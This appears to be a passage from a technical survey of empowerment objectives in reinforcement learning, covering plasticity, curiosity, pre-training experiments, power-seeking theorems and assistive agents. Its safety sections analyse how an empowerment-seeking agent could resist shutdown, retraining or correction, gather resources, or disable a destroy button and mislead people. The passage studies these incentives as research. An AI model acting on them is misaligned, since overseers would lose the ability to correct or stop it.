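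A designer can also raise the limit. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) argues that incoming and outgoing information share a limited capacity when both pass through the same finite interface, and that an agent can widen the interface, separate the two channels or store the relevant state internally. Under Theorem 4.8, widening only one side may not raise the limit. If the agent with the switch gets a second lamp, its two settings can still carry only two bits, so m stays the same.

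### Plasticity and a network's ability to keep learning

In machine learning, plasticity usually means a neural network's ability to keep learning from new data, which often declines over long training. Researchers study it by repeatedly changing what the network has to learn, for example by shuffling the labels on its training images or moving an agent from one Atari game to another. The plasticity in Theorem 4.8 is a different property, because an agent can have it without learning anything.

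The agent that copies the lamp, for example, follows a fixed rule. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup searched a fine grid of policies in a world with two states and two actions, and the most plastic policy in this sense was a fixed rule that took one action in each state. When they optimised plasticity with their equation, the agent had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. They also gave an agent a choice between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random cell. It headed for the random room, where its observations constantly changed its behaviour but there was little to learn.

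An agent can also learn a lot with zero plasticity. In a deterministic environment, the agent's past actions determine everything it observes, so the observations add no information, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that every agent there has zero plasticity. Consider the panel with two buttons and two lamps, where the agent presses one button to discover the wiring and then lights the lamp it wants. The agent's plasticity is zero if the wiring is fixed but one bit if a coin toss sets the wiring beforehand, although the agent does the same thing in both cases. Their general definition takes the maximum over a set of environments, but the maximum over the two fixed wirings is still zero, since each gives zero.

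Abel and colleagues suggest replacing the actions in the formula with the agent's policy or internal state. A fixed rule then has zero plasticity because its policy never changes, while a learner can have some plasticity even in a deterministic world if it acts partly at random. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) proposes separating learning from reaction by keeping the original measure but also reporting how much the agent's parameters change or how many learning steps it takes.

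A language model whose parameters no longer change illustrates the difference. According to Hadi, Abel suggested that such a model might be highly plastic within a single conversation but have zero plasticity over weeks or months. Theorem 4.8 therefore doesn't show that keeping a network trainable reduces control. New learning can reduce control by overwriting old skills, but that depends on how the agent stores what it learns, which the theorem doesn't cover.

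### Combining curiosity with control

Mantiuk and colleagues compared agents that seek knowledge with agents that seek control. Their novelty reward is the negative logarithm of a state's share of all visits, so a state with 1% of visits gives a reward of 6.6 bits and one with half of them gives one bit. They also tested information gain, and combined it with empowerment by adding or multiplying the two. They chose information gain over novelty for the combinations because information gain directly improves the model needed to calculate empowerment and had led to more thorough exploration.

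Adding empowerment to a reward for learning has a different effect in unfamiliar states than multiplying the two. The simpler of the two agents, the "tabular" one, counts the results of its actions from each position and direction. In a state where it has tried nothing, it estimates its empowerment as zero, so the product is also zero, but the sum still rewards it for what it might learn. Once it has learned everything about a state it can control, the product falls to zero again because nothing is left to learn, while the sum still rewards its empowerment.

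In the grid with ice and lava, the curious agent often died and the empowerment agent never left its starting state. The tabular agent that received the sum of their rewards discovered more states per death than either.

The second agent used Dreamer, a system that learns a compact description of the world from images. Calculating the full capacity took too much computation, so the researchers measured the mutual information between random actions and their results, which is a lower bound on one-step empowerment. After a million steps, the agent that sought only empowerment had explored the room where it started but hadn't got past the narrow exit. Combining the rewards helped again, but less than it had helped the tabular agent.

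Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents on intrinsic rewards alone in four kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or random. Afterwards they gave the agents an external reward in new grids of the same kind. Agents trained on novelty or information gain did better in deterministic grids, while those trained on empowerment did better in random ones. Agents trained on combinations of these rewards generally did at least as well as those trained on a single reward.

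The agents' behaviour during training helps explain this. In deterministic grids, empowerment agents settled in open areas far from walls and lava. In random grids they had to keep moving to stay in control, so they saw more. Agents that sought information gain got stuck watching walls that moved at random, because in practice they didn't distinguish what they had yet to learn from what nobody could predict. For agents that sought novelty, familiar places looked new because the agent's description of the world kept shifting slightly.

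An agent that seeks only knowledge can lose control, and one that seeks only control can stop learning, but seeking a simple sum of the two reduces both problems in these small worlds. The results also show that curiosity is very different from plasticity in the sense of Theorem 4.8, since curiosity prepared agents best for deterministic grids, where that plasticity is zero.

### Choosing what to represent

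An agent with limited memory can't let everything it observes change it permanently, so it has to choose what to keep. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) finds that representations learned through empowerment capture only the aspects of the world that matter for control. This saves memory, but a detail irrelevant to the agent's control now may matter after the agent moves or learns a new skill.

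*Agent-centric learning* (2025) uses the game Minecraft to illustrate the problem. An agent that maximises control over its surroundings might build a wooden fortress suited to the forest where it lives, but the fortress is no use once the agent moves to a desert. An agent that instead learns building techniques and the properties of materials can make a new shelter from whatever it finds.

Representational empowerment, which Dai and colleagues used to predict how finely people choose to observe, develops the same idea. If K is everything the agent currently represents and U is a sequence of T edits, such as adding, removing or refining a concept, then

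$$\mathcal{R}_T = \max_{p(U)} I(U; K_T \mid K_0).$$

As written, the formula rewards pointless variety. Ten edits that each give a concept a different name produce ten distinct representations, and the formula counts this as 3.3 bits. Dai and colleagues therefore also define a version that replaces K_T with the list of goals the agent can achieve using it. In that version, the choice of name adds nothing because it doesn't change the list.

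They also ran simulations based on the flask experiment, in which agents had to discover causal links among ten variables and, like the human participants, chose both how finely to observe and which variable to change. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false links. These are the scores on held-out tasks when medium observations were the most reliable:

| How the agent chose the level of detail | How it chose interventions | Score |
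|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.70 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.60 |
| Representational empowerment | At random | 0.51 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.43 |
| At random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.38 |

The choice of the level of detail in the observations mattered more than the choice of intervention. Ordinary empowerment was a poor guide to the level of detail because it was always highest for the finest observations, which distinguish the most states. An agent that used it for both choices scored only 0.12.

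The best level of detail also depended on how many interventions the agent had to learn from. When coarse observations were the most reliable, agents guided by representational empowerment still chose fine ones 91% of the time if they had 1,000 interventions, because they could average out the noise. With 20 interventions, they chose coarse observations 59% of the time. The control an agent has after learning likewise depends on how much experience it can get.

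In another experiment, a language model proposed new concepts and rules for planning in two kinds of grid world. One agent, the "Curator", kept a proposal only if the goals it made achievable outweighed a penalty for storing it. It kept a general rule for getting a key before going on, but discarded one for picking up an object at a particular position. Another agent, the "Hoarder", kept every proposal that worked reliably, which made it worse at using what it had learned. On held-out tasks in the two worlds, the Hoarder succeeded 3% and 6% of the time, compared with 47% and 48% for the Curator.

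Dai and colleagues describe the Curator's score as a practical rule, not an estimate of channel capacity. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for keeping what opens up new goals than for the information measure. They ran it three times in each kind of world and treat the results as preliminary.

The Curator also relied on a guess about which goals would matter later. One held-out task required placing two pairs of objects side by side, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model had proposed only practice goals that involved a single object or the agent itself, so a concept such as "next to" could never be useful enough to keep.

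## Whether empowered states help with later tasks

The Curator had to guess which goals would matter later, whereas one of the original hopes for empowerment was that an agent could prepare for later goals without guessing. Salge, Glackin and Polani open their 2013 introduction by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how their lives would differ without one. Salge and colleagues call this advantage "preparedness" and propose empowerment as a way to measure it. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" is that seeking empowerment, with no task in mind, produces behaviour that is useful for a range of goals. They present this as a conjecture and leave open when empowerment would help with a task specified later.

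All three views about which control to count depend on some version of the hypothesis that empowered states help with later tasks. A state that permits many outcomes is worth reaching only if somebody may later want one of them. Mastered skills are useful only if later tasks require them. The third view depends on the hypothesis most, because under it the agent gives up control now to gain more later, which is a bad trade if the extra outcomes never matter.

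### A guarantee for evenly spread rewards

In an early formal result, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that skills trained to maximise mutual information do not, in general, include the best policy for every possible reward, however many skills the agent learns. They also proved that the average of the skills' distributions over states is the best starting point for adapting to an unknown reward, in the sense that it minimises the shortfall in reward plus an information penalty for moving away from the starting point, under the worst possible reward.

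In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues consider a simpler kind of adaptation. An agent in state s₀ has already learned a set of skills. It then receives a reward function and uses whichever skill earns the most on average. Their Theorem 4.3 states that

$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \sum_s p(s \mid s_0, z)\, r(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c = \max_{x>0} \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx 0.80.$$

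Here p(s | s₀, z) is the probability that an agent using skill z is in state s at a random future time, and r(s) is the reward in that state. The sum is the average reward from skill z, and J averages the best skill's reward over many random reward functions. I is the mutual information between skill and future state, in nats, and c is a constant from the proof. Since c√(2π) is about 2.02, the agent can expect at least about half a unit of reward for each nat of control, or about 0.34 for each bit.

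The rewards have to be spread evenly across states. In the simplest version, each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states. The variance grows with the number of states so that splitting every state in two doesn't change the distribution of returns, as long as each skill visits both halves equally often.

The proof first compares one skill with picking a skill at random. The best skill does at least as well as the better of these two options. Both options have an average return of zero over all reward functions, so the better one earns, on average, half of the typical gap between them. The gap depends on how far the skill's distribution over future states is from the average distribution over all skills, $\bar p(s)$. For N states, the distance is

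$$d_z = \sqrt{N \sum_s \big(p(s \mid s_0, z) - \bar p(s)\big)^2},$$

and the comparison gives J ≥ d_z/√(2π) for every skill. The second step shows that skills can't carry much information unless these distances are large. Specifically, I is at most c times the root mean square of the distances. Combining the two steps gives the theorem.

If the agent has two skills that reliably lead to different states, both distances are 1. The first step guarantees a return of 0.40, and the second lowers the guarantee to 0.34. The true value of J is 0.80. The guarantee gets looser as the number of outcomes grows, as the table shows for worlds where the agent can reliably reach all N states.

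| Outcomes | Control | Return from the best skill | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2.06 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 7.06 | 1.37 |
| 256 | 8 bits | 45.2 | 2.75 |

Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in small examples, and that the bound tightens as each action becomes more reliable. The bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

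The I in the theorem is calculated from the skills the agent has already learned, so it is effective empowerment. For an agent in front of Room C without the code, I is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem applies to potential empowerment only if the agent has learned the best possible skills.

The theorem also extends to an agent that is still learning. Suppose the task arrives after n episodes of practice. The bound holds for every set of skills the agent might have by then, so it also holds on average:

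$$\mathbb{E}\big[J \text{ after } n \text{ episodes}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathcal{C}_n^L(s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

with control after learning measured in nats. This is the strongest theoretical support for the third view, because it connects later reward to the control the agent will have when the task arrives. But it assumes that the agent is at s₀ at that moment and immediately knows which skill suits the reward. A real agent may need many attempts to find out. The guarantee is also only a minimum, and a place with a higher minimum can still be the worse place to be.

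### When more bits mean worse preparation

Ji and colleagues construct such a case. From the first of two places, an agent has two skills, each of which always reaches its own outcome, so it has one bit of control. From the second, it has three skills. Each reaches its own outcome with probability 23/30 (about 77%) and each of the other two with probability 7/60, so the agent has only about 0.57 bits of control. Yet the average return from the best skill is higher from the second place, at 0.95, than from the first, at 0.80.

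The exact numbers depend on the variance of each reward, which is 2 in the first place and 3 in the second because each place counts as a separate world with its own number of outcomes. If both places were in the same world, the variances would be equal. With a variance of 1, the first place would give a slightly higher return, 0.56 against 0.55. The example would still work with a small change. If each of the three skills succeeds 80% of the time, the second place has less empowerment, at 0.66 bits, but prepares the agent better, with a return of 0.59.

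Blurring reduces information more than it reduces reward. A switch that fails one time in ten loses nearly half of its control, but an agent that uses it to choose the larger of two random rewards loses only a fifth of its return. A third outcome gives the agent another chance of a high reward, so an agent with three less reliable outcomes can earn more than one with two perfectly reliable outcomes.

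In a continuous world, an agent can have many bits of control even when its choice of skill barely affects its return. Suppose an agent has 1,024 skills, each leading to its own spot within a millimetre of the same point, and γ is 0.9. Anyone who measured the agent's final position exactly could identify the skill, unless the clock stopped before the agent moved, so the agent has nine bits of control. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the returns from any two skills differ by at most 0.0018. Ji and colleagues prove that the information can grow without limit while the difference in returns approaches zero.

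Adding noise, as Jung and colleagues did, keeps the information finite, but it solves the practical problem only if the noise matches the scale at which rewards vary. A millimetre matters to a surgeon but not to a taxi driver, so choosing the right amount of noise requires knowing the tasks, and empowerment was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Even in a small finite world, control may not help an agent earn reward if rewards vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose an agent can go to any room in a hotel with 1,024 identical rooms. The hotel is pleasant on some days and unpleasant on others, but equally so in every room. The agent has up to ten bits of control, and none of it affects the reward. Ji and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any number of outcomes and any total amount of variation in the rewards. More generally, their bound is proportional to the square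 root of the variance in the direction where rewards vary least, so it falls to zero if they don't vary at all in some direction.

Measuring control over only the ball or the inventory, as the SEE researchers did, can reduce this problem, but it builds in some knowledge of the tasks. Ji and colleagues call their theorem a "partial answer" to Salge and colleagues' hypothesis, and the counterexamples show that the hypothesis doesn't hold in general.

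### Practising before the task arrives

The experiments on later tasks mostly use goals spread evenly over a small map, which is close to the case where the theory favours empowerment. Gregor and colleagues ran one in 2016 as a "proof-of-principle". An agent practised in a 15-by-15 grid with four rooms, where its only reward was for control. After different amounts of practice, the researchers placed an external reward at a fixed cell and trained the agent on the control reward plus 30 times the external one. The agent learned to collect the external reward significantly faster than one that started from scratch.

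This is evidence that practising control can be useful, but the comparison favoured the practised agent. It had more total experience of the grid, and any sensible form of exploration might have helped it learn the way through the doors. The experiment also used only one reward location. The agent didn't choose where to practise based on how much control it would gain, so the result doesn't test the same paper's argument that an agent should choose this way.

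Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested potential empowerment more systematically. They calculated the exact empowerment of every cell in a grid, trained a policy to seek high values, and then retrained that policy to reach a goal. Only the reward changed between the two stages. With a horizon of 32 steps, the agent could reach most of the grid from almost anywhere, so the empowerment map was nearly flat and gave little guidance. They therefore combined all horizons up to the length of an episode:

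$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{k+1}$ is empowerment over k + 1 steps and λ, which they set to 0.95, gives longer horizons less weight. Performance depended heavily on the choice of a single horizon but hardly at all on λ.

They compared two empowerment-based starting points for learning: the mix of actions that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds when it calculates capacity, and a policy that travels to highly empowered cells. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an action more likely when reward follows it, learned new goals faster from either starting point than from scratch. The policy that travelled to empowered cells did best, so in this grid, going to a good position prepared an agent better than varying its actions as informatively as possible wherever it happened to be.

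The benefit depended on the learning algorithm:

| Algorithm | Effect of pre-training on empowerment |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline to reduce noise | Faster learning |
| Actor-critic, which also learns to predict reward | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO, a widely used actor-critic method | No clear improvement, no harm |
| DQN, which learns the value of each action | Faster learning and somewhat better final results |

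Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment reduces the noise in learning, which would explain why it adds little to algorithms that already reduce that noise well. That is plausible, but the algorithms were also tested on different tasks. REINFORCE and actor-critic agents received their position directly and learned each goal separately, in 835 runs per algorithm. PPO and DQN agents received images that showed a different random goal in each episode.

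The gains may have a simpler explanation. An agent that starts by heading for the most open part of the grid is closer, on average, to a randomly chosen goal, so a policy trained to go to the middle of the map might do as well without any empowerment calculation. Schneider and colleagues compared their agents only with untrained ones, not with agents that had practised something else, so their results can't rule this out. They also gave the agent exact scores computed from the environment, so it didn't have to estimate control in places it didn't know.

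Mantiuk and colleagues calculated empowerment from what their agents had learned, and compared practice guided by it with other kinds of practice. Empowerment worked better than curiosity in random grids but not in deterministic ones. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that the value of practising control depends on the environment where the agent will later work.

### A bonus for passing through empowered states

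Garg and colleagues used empowerment during the task itself. Their agents had to reach goals in OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and robot tasks, and received no reward until they succeeded. Each agent learned equally from its own attempts and from recordings of earlier behaviour. The researchers had already estimated potential empowerment from those recordings, and they used the estimates unchanged to encourage exploration.

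Adding a state's empowerment to the reward at every step would encourage the agent to stay where empowerment is high. Suppose a junction in a maze has five bits of empowerment and the goal is in a dead end with one bit. An agent that waits at the junction for 100 steps collects a bonus of 500, but one that spends half of those steps at the goal collects only 300.

Garg and colleagues instead trained a network B to predict the highest empowerment anywhere along the path that contains the current step:

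$$B(s_t, a_t) \approx \max_{0 \le k \le T} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(s_k),$$

where T is the last step of the path. In the example, the maximum is five bits at every step of both paths. The agent still has a reason to visit the junction, but once it has been there it loses nothing by leaving, and the goal can determine where it goes next. The maximum has to cover earlier steps as well as later ones, because otherwise the bonus would fall as soon as the agent left the junction. This resembles the bonus of Lidayan and colleagues based on the highest control achieved so far. As a further safeguard, Garg and colleagues gradually reduced the bonus to zero by halfway through training.

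The experiments covered four tasks, each with one or more sets of recordings, making nine combinations, and used five random seeds for each combination. The bonus improved on the standard agent in five of them and roughly matched it in the other four.

| Task | Goals | Recordings where the bonus helped | Recordings where it made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moves a cube | 30 | Purposeful; noisy | None |
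| Ant crosses a maze | 25 | Purposeful; short fragments | Nearly random |
| Point crosses a maze with teleporters | 41 | Short fragments | Purposeful |
| Ant pushes a ball | 8 | None | Purposeful; short fragments |

Surprisingly, the empowerment bonus didn't help the ant learn the ball task faster, even though the estimated empowerment peaked around the ball, as it should, and the ant had to walk to the ball before it could do anything else. Evidently, accurate estimates of empowerment aren't enough if finding the controllable object isn't what slows the agent's learning.

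The empowerment bonus also improved the results of agents that already received a novelty bonus in the cube task and both mazes. However, the researchers tried three weights for the empowerment bonus in each combination and reported the best, while the standard agent had no such setting to adjust. With five seeds, picking the best of three makes an improvement somewhat more likely by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation in the ant maze with purposeful recordings, where all three weights beat the standard agent. In the cube task the weight mattered more, and the smallest of the three helped only slightly.

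### Comparing the three kinds of control on equal terms

These experiments use different kinds of empowerment, but none compares seeking present control with seeking control after learning. Each compares the kind of empowerment it uses with something else.

| Experiment | What the agent sought | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Gregor and colleagues | Effective empowerment | No practice |
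| Schneider and colleagues | Exact potential empowerment | No practice; informative actions |
| Mantiuk and colleagues | One-step control under a learned model | Novelty, information gain and combinations |
| Garg and colleagues | Potential empowerment estimated from recordings | No bonus; novelty; learned skills |

Mantiuk and colleagues came closest with the agents that sought both control and information, but that combination only roughly approximates control after learning. Garg and colleagues had estimates of effective empowerment from the older methods they adapted, but compared them with their own estimates only as maps, not as exploration bonuses.

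A direct comparison could use many versions of the hallway that differ in the number of outcomes and the practice time in each room.

1. Every agent starts with the same skills, the same learning algorithm and the same amount of experience to spend.
2. The agents differ only in the score by which they choose a room: potential empowerment, effective empowerment now, or control after learning. Two control groups choose at random or by novelty.
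3. Each agent practises in its room for n episodes without knowing what the task will be.
4. The researchers then draw a task and give every agent the same short time to work out which skill to use.
5. They record the reward and repeat the procedure for many tasks and many values of n.

In the first round, the researchers would give the agents correct scores, so that the results would depend on what the agents seek and not on how well they estimate it. In a simulation, the researchers could measure control after learning directly by copying the agent, letting the copies practise in each room for n episodes, and testing what they can do. In the second round, the agents would have to estimate the scores themselves. If the agents seeking control after learning won the first round but lost the second, the third view would be right about the goal but impractical with current estimators.

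The draw of tasks needs as much care as the scores. Suppose each task is to bring about one outcome, drawn evenly from the 276 in the three original rooms, and the agent can't leave its room. With the practice times assumed earlier, the percentage of tasks it could complete would be:

| Episodes of practice | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,400 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
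| 100,000 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 92.8% |

The first two rows match control after learning, which favours Room A at 100 episodes and Room B at 1,400, but the third row does not. After 100,000 episodes, expected control is only 0.8 bits in Room C and four in Room B, yet an agent in Room C would complete more tasks on average. If success depends on the number of outcomes, a one-in-ten chance of 256 outcomes is worth more than a certain 16. Empowerment ranks the rooms differently because its logarithm compresses the difference between 16 and 256. Room C overtakes Room B at 62,500 episodes when measured by tasks completed, but at 500,000 when measured in bits.

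If every outcome instead has a normally distributed reward and the agent picks the best one it can reach, having many outcomes matters less, and Room C overtakes Room B only at about 625,000 episodes. The experiment therefore needs several kinds of task, including some whose rewards are concentrated in one room. Otherwise, one kind of control might win only because of which tasks the researchers chose.

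## What the choice means for AI safety and for helping people

An agent with many options is well prepared for many tasks, but it also has more to lose if somebody switches it off. How much it has to lose depends partly on whether it counts control it has yet to learn. For an assistant that tries to increase a person's control instead of its own, the same choice affects whether it does a task for the person or teaches them to do it.

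### Power as the average best reward

Turner and colleagues define POWER as how well an agent could do, on average, over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here V*_R is the largest total discounted reward any policy can collect from state s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does, and rescales the rest so that a constant reward of 1 gives a POWER of 1.

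If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of k rewards averages k/(k+1). An agent that can reach k outcomes and stay in the best one therefore has a POWER of about k/(k+1) when γ is close to 1. In the hallway, Room C has the highest POWER despite its lock, because V*_R is the value under an optimal policy, which includes the right code.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a second version that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows for each reward. In their example with 10^(10^10) actions, which has five final outcomes, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 with these rewards. It scores 3/4 once it can choose among three of the outcomes, and 5/6 once it can choose among all five. An agent can therefore gain power by learning as well as by moving. Applied to the hallway, the two versions give these values:

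| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER with optimal policies | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| With policies the agent knows now | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| With policies it would know after 1,400 episodes | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The rooms rank in the same order in the three rows as they do under potential empowerment, effective empowerment and control after learning, respectively, so measuring power by reward instead of information doesn't settle which kind of control to count.

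### What the power-seeking theorems show

Turner and colleagues' best-known results use the version with optimal policies. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in any of three other states, and can stay wherever it ends up. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 other states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of assignments.

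Their theorems generalise this argument. If the agent could stay in at least one state other than a given one, then for any reward function, at least half of its rearrangements make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the given state. That state could be standing in the middle of a room or being off. An agent that does best by ending up elsewhere can still walk through the middle of the room, but it has to avoid the off state altogether because it can't leave it. By a related theorem, under certain conditions, an action that leads to a copy of everything another action offers, and perhaps more, tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER.

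However, optimal policies don't always seek POWER. In one small graph, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and going north-east leads to one with 0.67, yet north-east is the better choice for two-thirds of the random reward functions. From the northern state, the agent has one more place to end up, but it must take a detour to reach the others.

The word "most" here depends on counting every rearrangement of a reward function equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be much likelier in practice, since designers try to choose good rewards. A designer could, for instance, give a high reward for being off when somebody asks. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, reports that critics including Thorstad and Tarsney object that the generality of the results comes from the assumed distribution of rewards. Oberman accepts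 the objection and uses a measure of power that doesn't need such a distribution.

The theorems also assume a finite world that the agent observes completely. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, relaxes the assumption of optimal policies and finds similar tendencies in many decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. That makes the results more relevant to trained systems, but it does not establish which parameters training is likely to produce. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

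### An agent that seeks its own empowerment

For the agents in these theorems, options are a means to some other reward. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has a more direct reason to avoid shutdown, because once it is off, it has zero bits of control on all three views. This holds without any assumption about the distribution of rewards.

The strength of this reason depends on which control the agent counts. The table shows the total number of bits an agent would expect to lose from two kinds of human intervention in the earlier planning example, where γ is 0.9 and mastering Room B takes three periods of practice.

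| Intervention | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment with present skills | Control after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off an unskilled agent in Room B | 40 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Erasing the skills of an agent that has mastered Room B | 0 | 30 | 8.1 |

With a 15-bit penalty for resisting shutdown, the unskilled agent would accept shutdown if it counted only its present skills, but would resist if it counted control after learning. Expecting to learn therefore gives it more reason to survive. It would have even more to lose if it counted potential empowerment. In every state, an agent that counts potential empowerment has at least as much to lose as one that counts control after learning, because control after learning can't exceed potential empowerment.

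The order changes when somebody wants to retrain the agent. Erasing its skills doesn't change how much control is possible in the room, so an agent that counts potential empowerment has no reason to resist. An agent that counts present skills expects its empowerment to stay at one bit permanently. An agent that counts control after learning loses only the time it needs to practise again. None of the three is the safest choice for both interventions.

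Control after learning also gives an agent reasons to gather resources that the other two measures don't. An agent in Room B would benefit from more practice time, a larger memory or a better learning algorithm, even if these changed nothing about the room. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies that value the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others.

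So far, these claims rest only on argument. In experiments, empowerment-seeking agents have protected themselves and collected materials. Mohamed and Rezende's agent walled itself off from lava, and some SEE agents shut out enemies and made tools. But these agents were not seeking control they had yet to learn, and nobody in those worlds was trying to switch them off. Experiments have yet to settle whether an agent that counts future learning would resist people more than one that doesn't.

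### Increasing a person's control

An assistant can use a person's empowerment as its reward, so it doesn't have to work out what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes a simple version that Du and colleagues proposed in 2020. Their assistant simulates random actions by the person and estimates empowerment from how widely the final states spread. This ignores how people actually behave. Random steps rarely take anyone across a large building, so unlocking a door at the far end would hardly change the estimate, even for someone who walks there every day.

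Myers and colleagues, who wrote that 2024 paper, instead measure control under the person's current policy. Their assistant maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s_+ \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where a^H is the person's action and s₊ is the state at a random future time. They estimate the mutual information much as the EELMA method does for language-model agents, from the difference between a score that takes the person's action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant receives this difference as a reward. Training alternates between collecting experience with the person, updating the scores and improving the assistant.

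They first tested the method in a grid where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move obstacles. With two obstacles, it did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, although it learned more slowly. With more obstacles, it earned significantly more reward than Du's method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random.

The second test was the cooking game Overcooked, with a program trained to imitate human players in the person's place. These are the average rewards:

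| Kitchen | Control under current policy | Inferring the person's reward | Spread of random actions | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. It followed the person's lead because that gave the person's actions more effect. The new method beat the random assistant by 21–40%. The other two methods rarely beat the random assistant, so the new method's large lead over them is weaker evidence than it seems.

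Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently long horizon, a person's empowerment puts a lower limit on the average reward they obtain. Like the guarantee of Ji and colleagues, this assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over states. It also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and chooses better actions more often than worse ones. But a real person may want few of the futures an assistant makes available. The paper gives the example of a couple who can go to fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised their options might discourage them from starting a family.

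### Modelling what people can actually achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead of actions. Their robot doesn't try to guess a person's actual goal. It has a model of how the person would behave under each possible goal, including their mistakes and their expectations about other people. For each goal g, the robot calculates C_g(s), the probability that the person will attain it from state s, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

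$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^2.$$

Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has one bit of power. Someone who can attain any of four goals, but only half of the time, has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or zero bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. The general formula allows any exponent above 1, and the paper argues that 2 is a natural choice.

This robot would limit the number of options it offers. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. The person's power is highest with 19 options, when they get what they want about 53% of the time. Beyond 19, the added mistakes reduce the person's power more than the extra choice increases it. Channel capacity, which assumes the best possible use of the options, would never fall if the robot added more.

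If practice made the person 50 times as likely to pick the right option, the best number would rise to 49. The framework can represent such learning because the person's behaviour may depend on the state, which may include what they have learned. Its objective also counts power at later times. But the paper doesn't model how people learn, and Heitzig and Potham present it as an intuition that the robot would teach useful skills.

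They also analyse a simple case in which the robot could disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It would probably leave the pause button working unless the person lost too much power while it was paused or the person was too likely to use one of the buttons. It would usually disable the destroy button, because the person would lose its help permanently. A robot whose only objective is human power can therefore have a reason to protect itself, and that reason gets stronger the more the person depends on it. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain their goals.

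### Doing the task or teaching it

Suppose a student has to solve 16 kinds of maths problem and can solve two of them. An assistant could solve whichever problem the student chose, which would immediately give the student four bits of control. (If the assistant chose the problem, the student would have no control.) Or it could teach the student for three periods. The student would have one bit of control during those periods and four bits afterwards, without help.

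| | Now | After three periods, with the assistant | After three periods, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant solves the problems | 4 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| The assistant teaches | 1 bit | 4 bits | 4 bits |

Potential empowerment is four bits in every case, because some policy available to the student solves every problem. An assistant maximising it therefore has no reason to teach or even to help. Effective empowerment under the student's current policy favours solving the problems. Control after learning favours teaching only if one measures the student's control without the assistant. If the assistant will always be there, teaching and solving the problems both lead to four bits, but solving them avoids three periods of low control.

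Adding up control over time makes the condition more exact. Teaching reduces the student's control by three bits in each of the three lesson periods, and increases it by three bits in each later period when the student has to manage alone. It therefore gives more total control if the student will be without the assistant for more than three periods.

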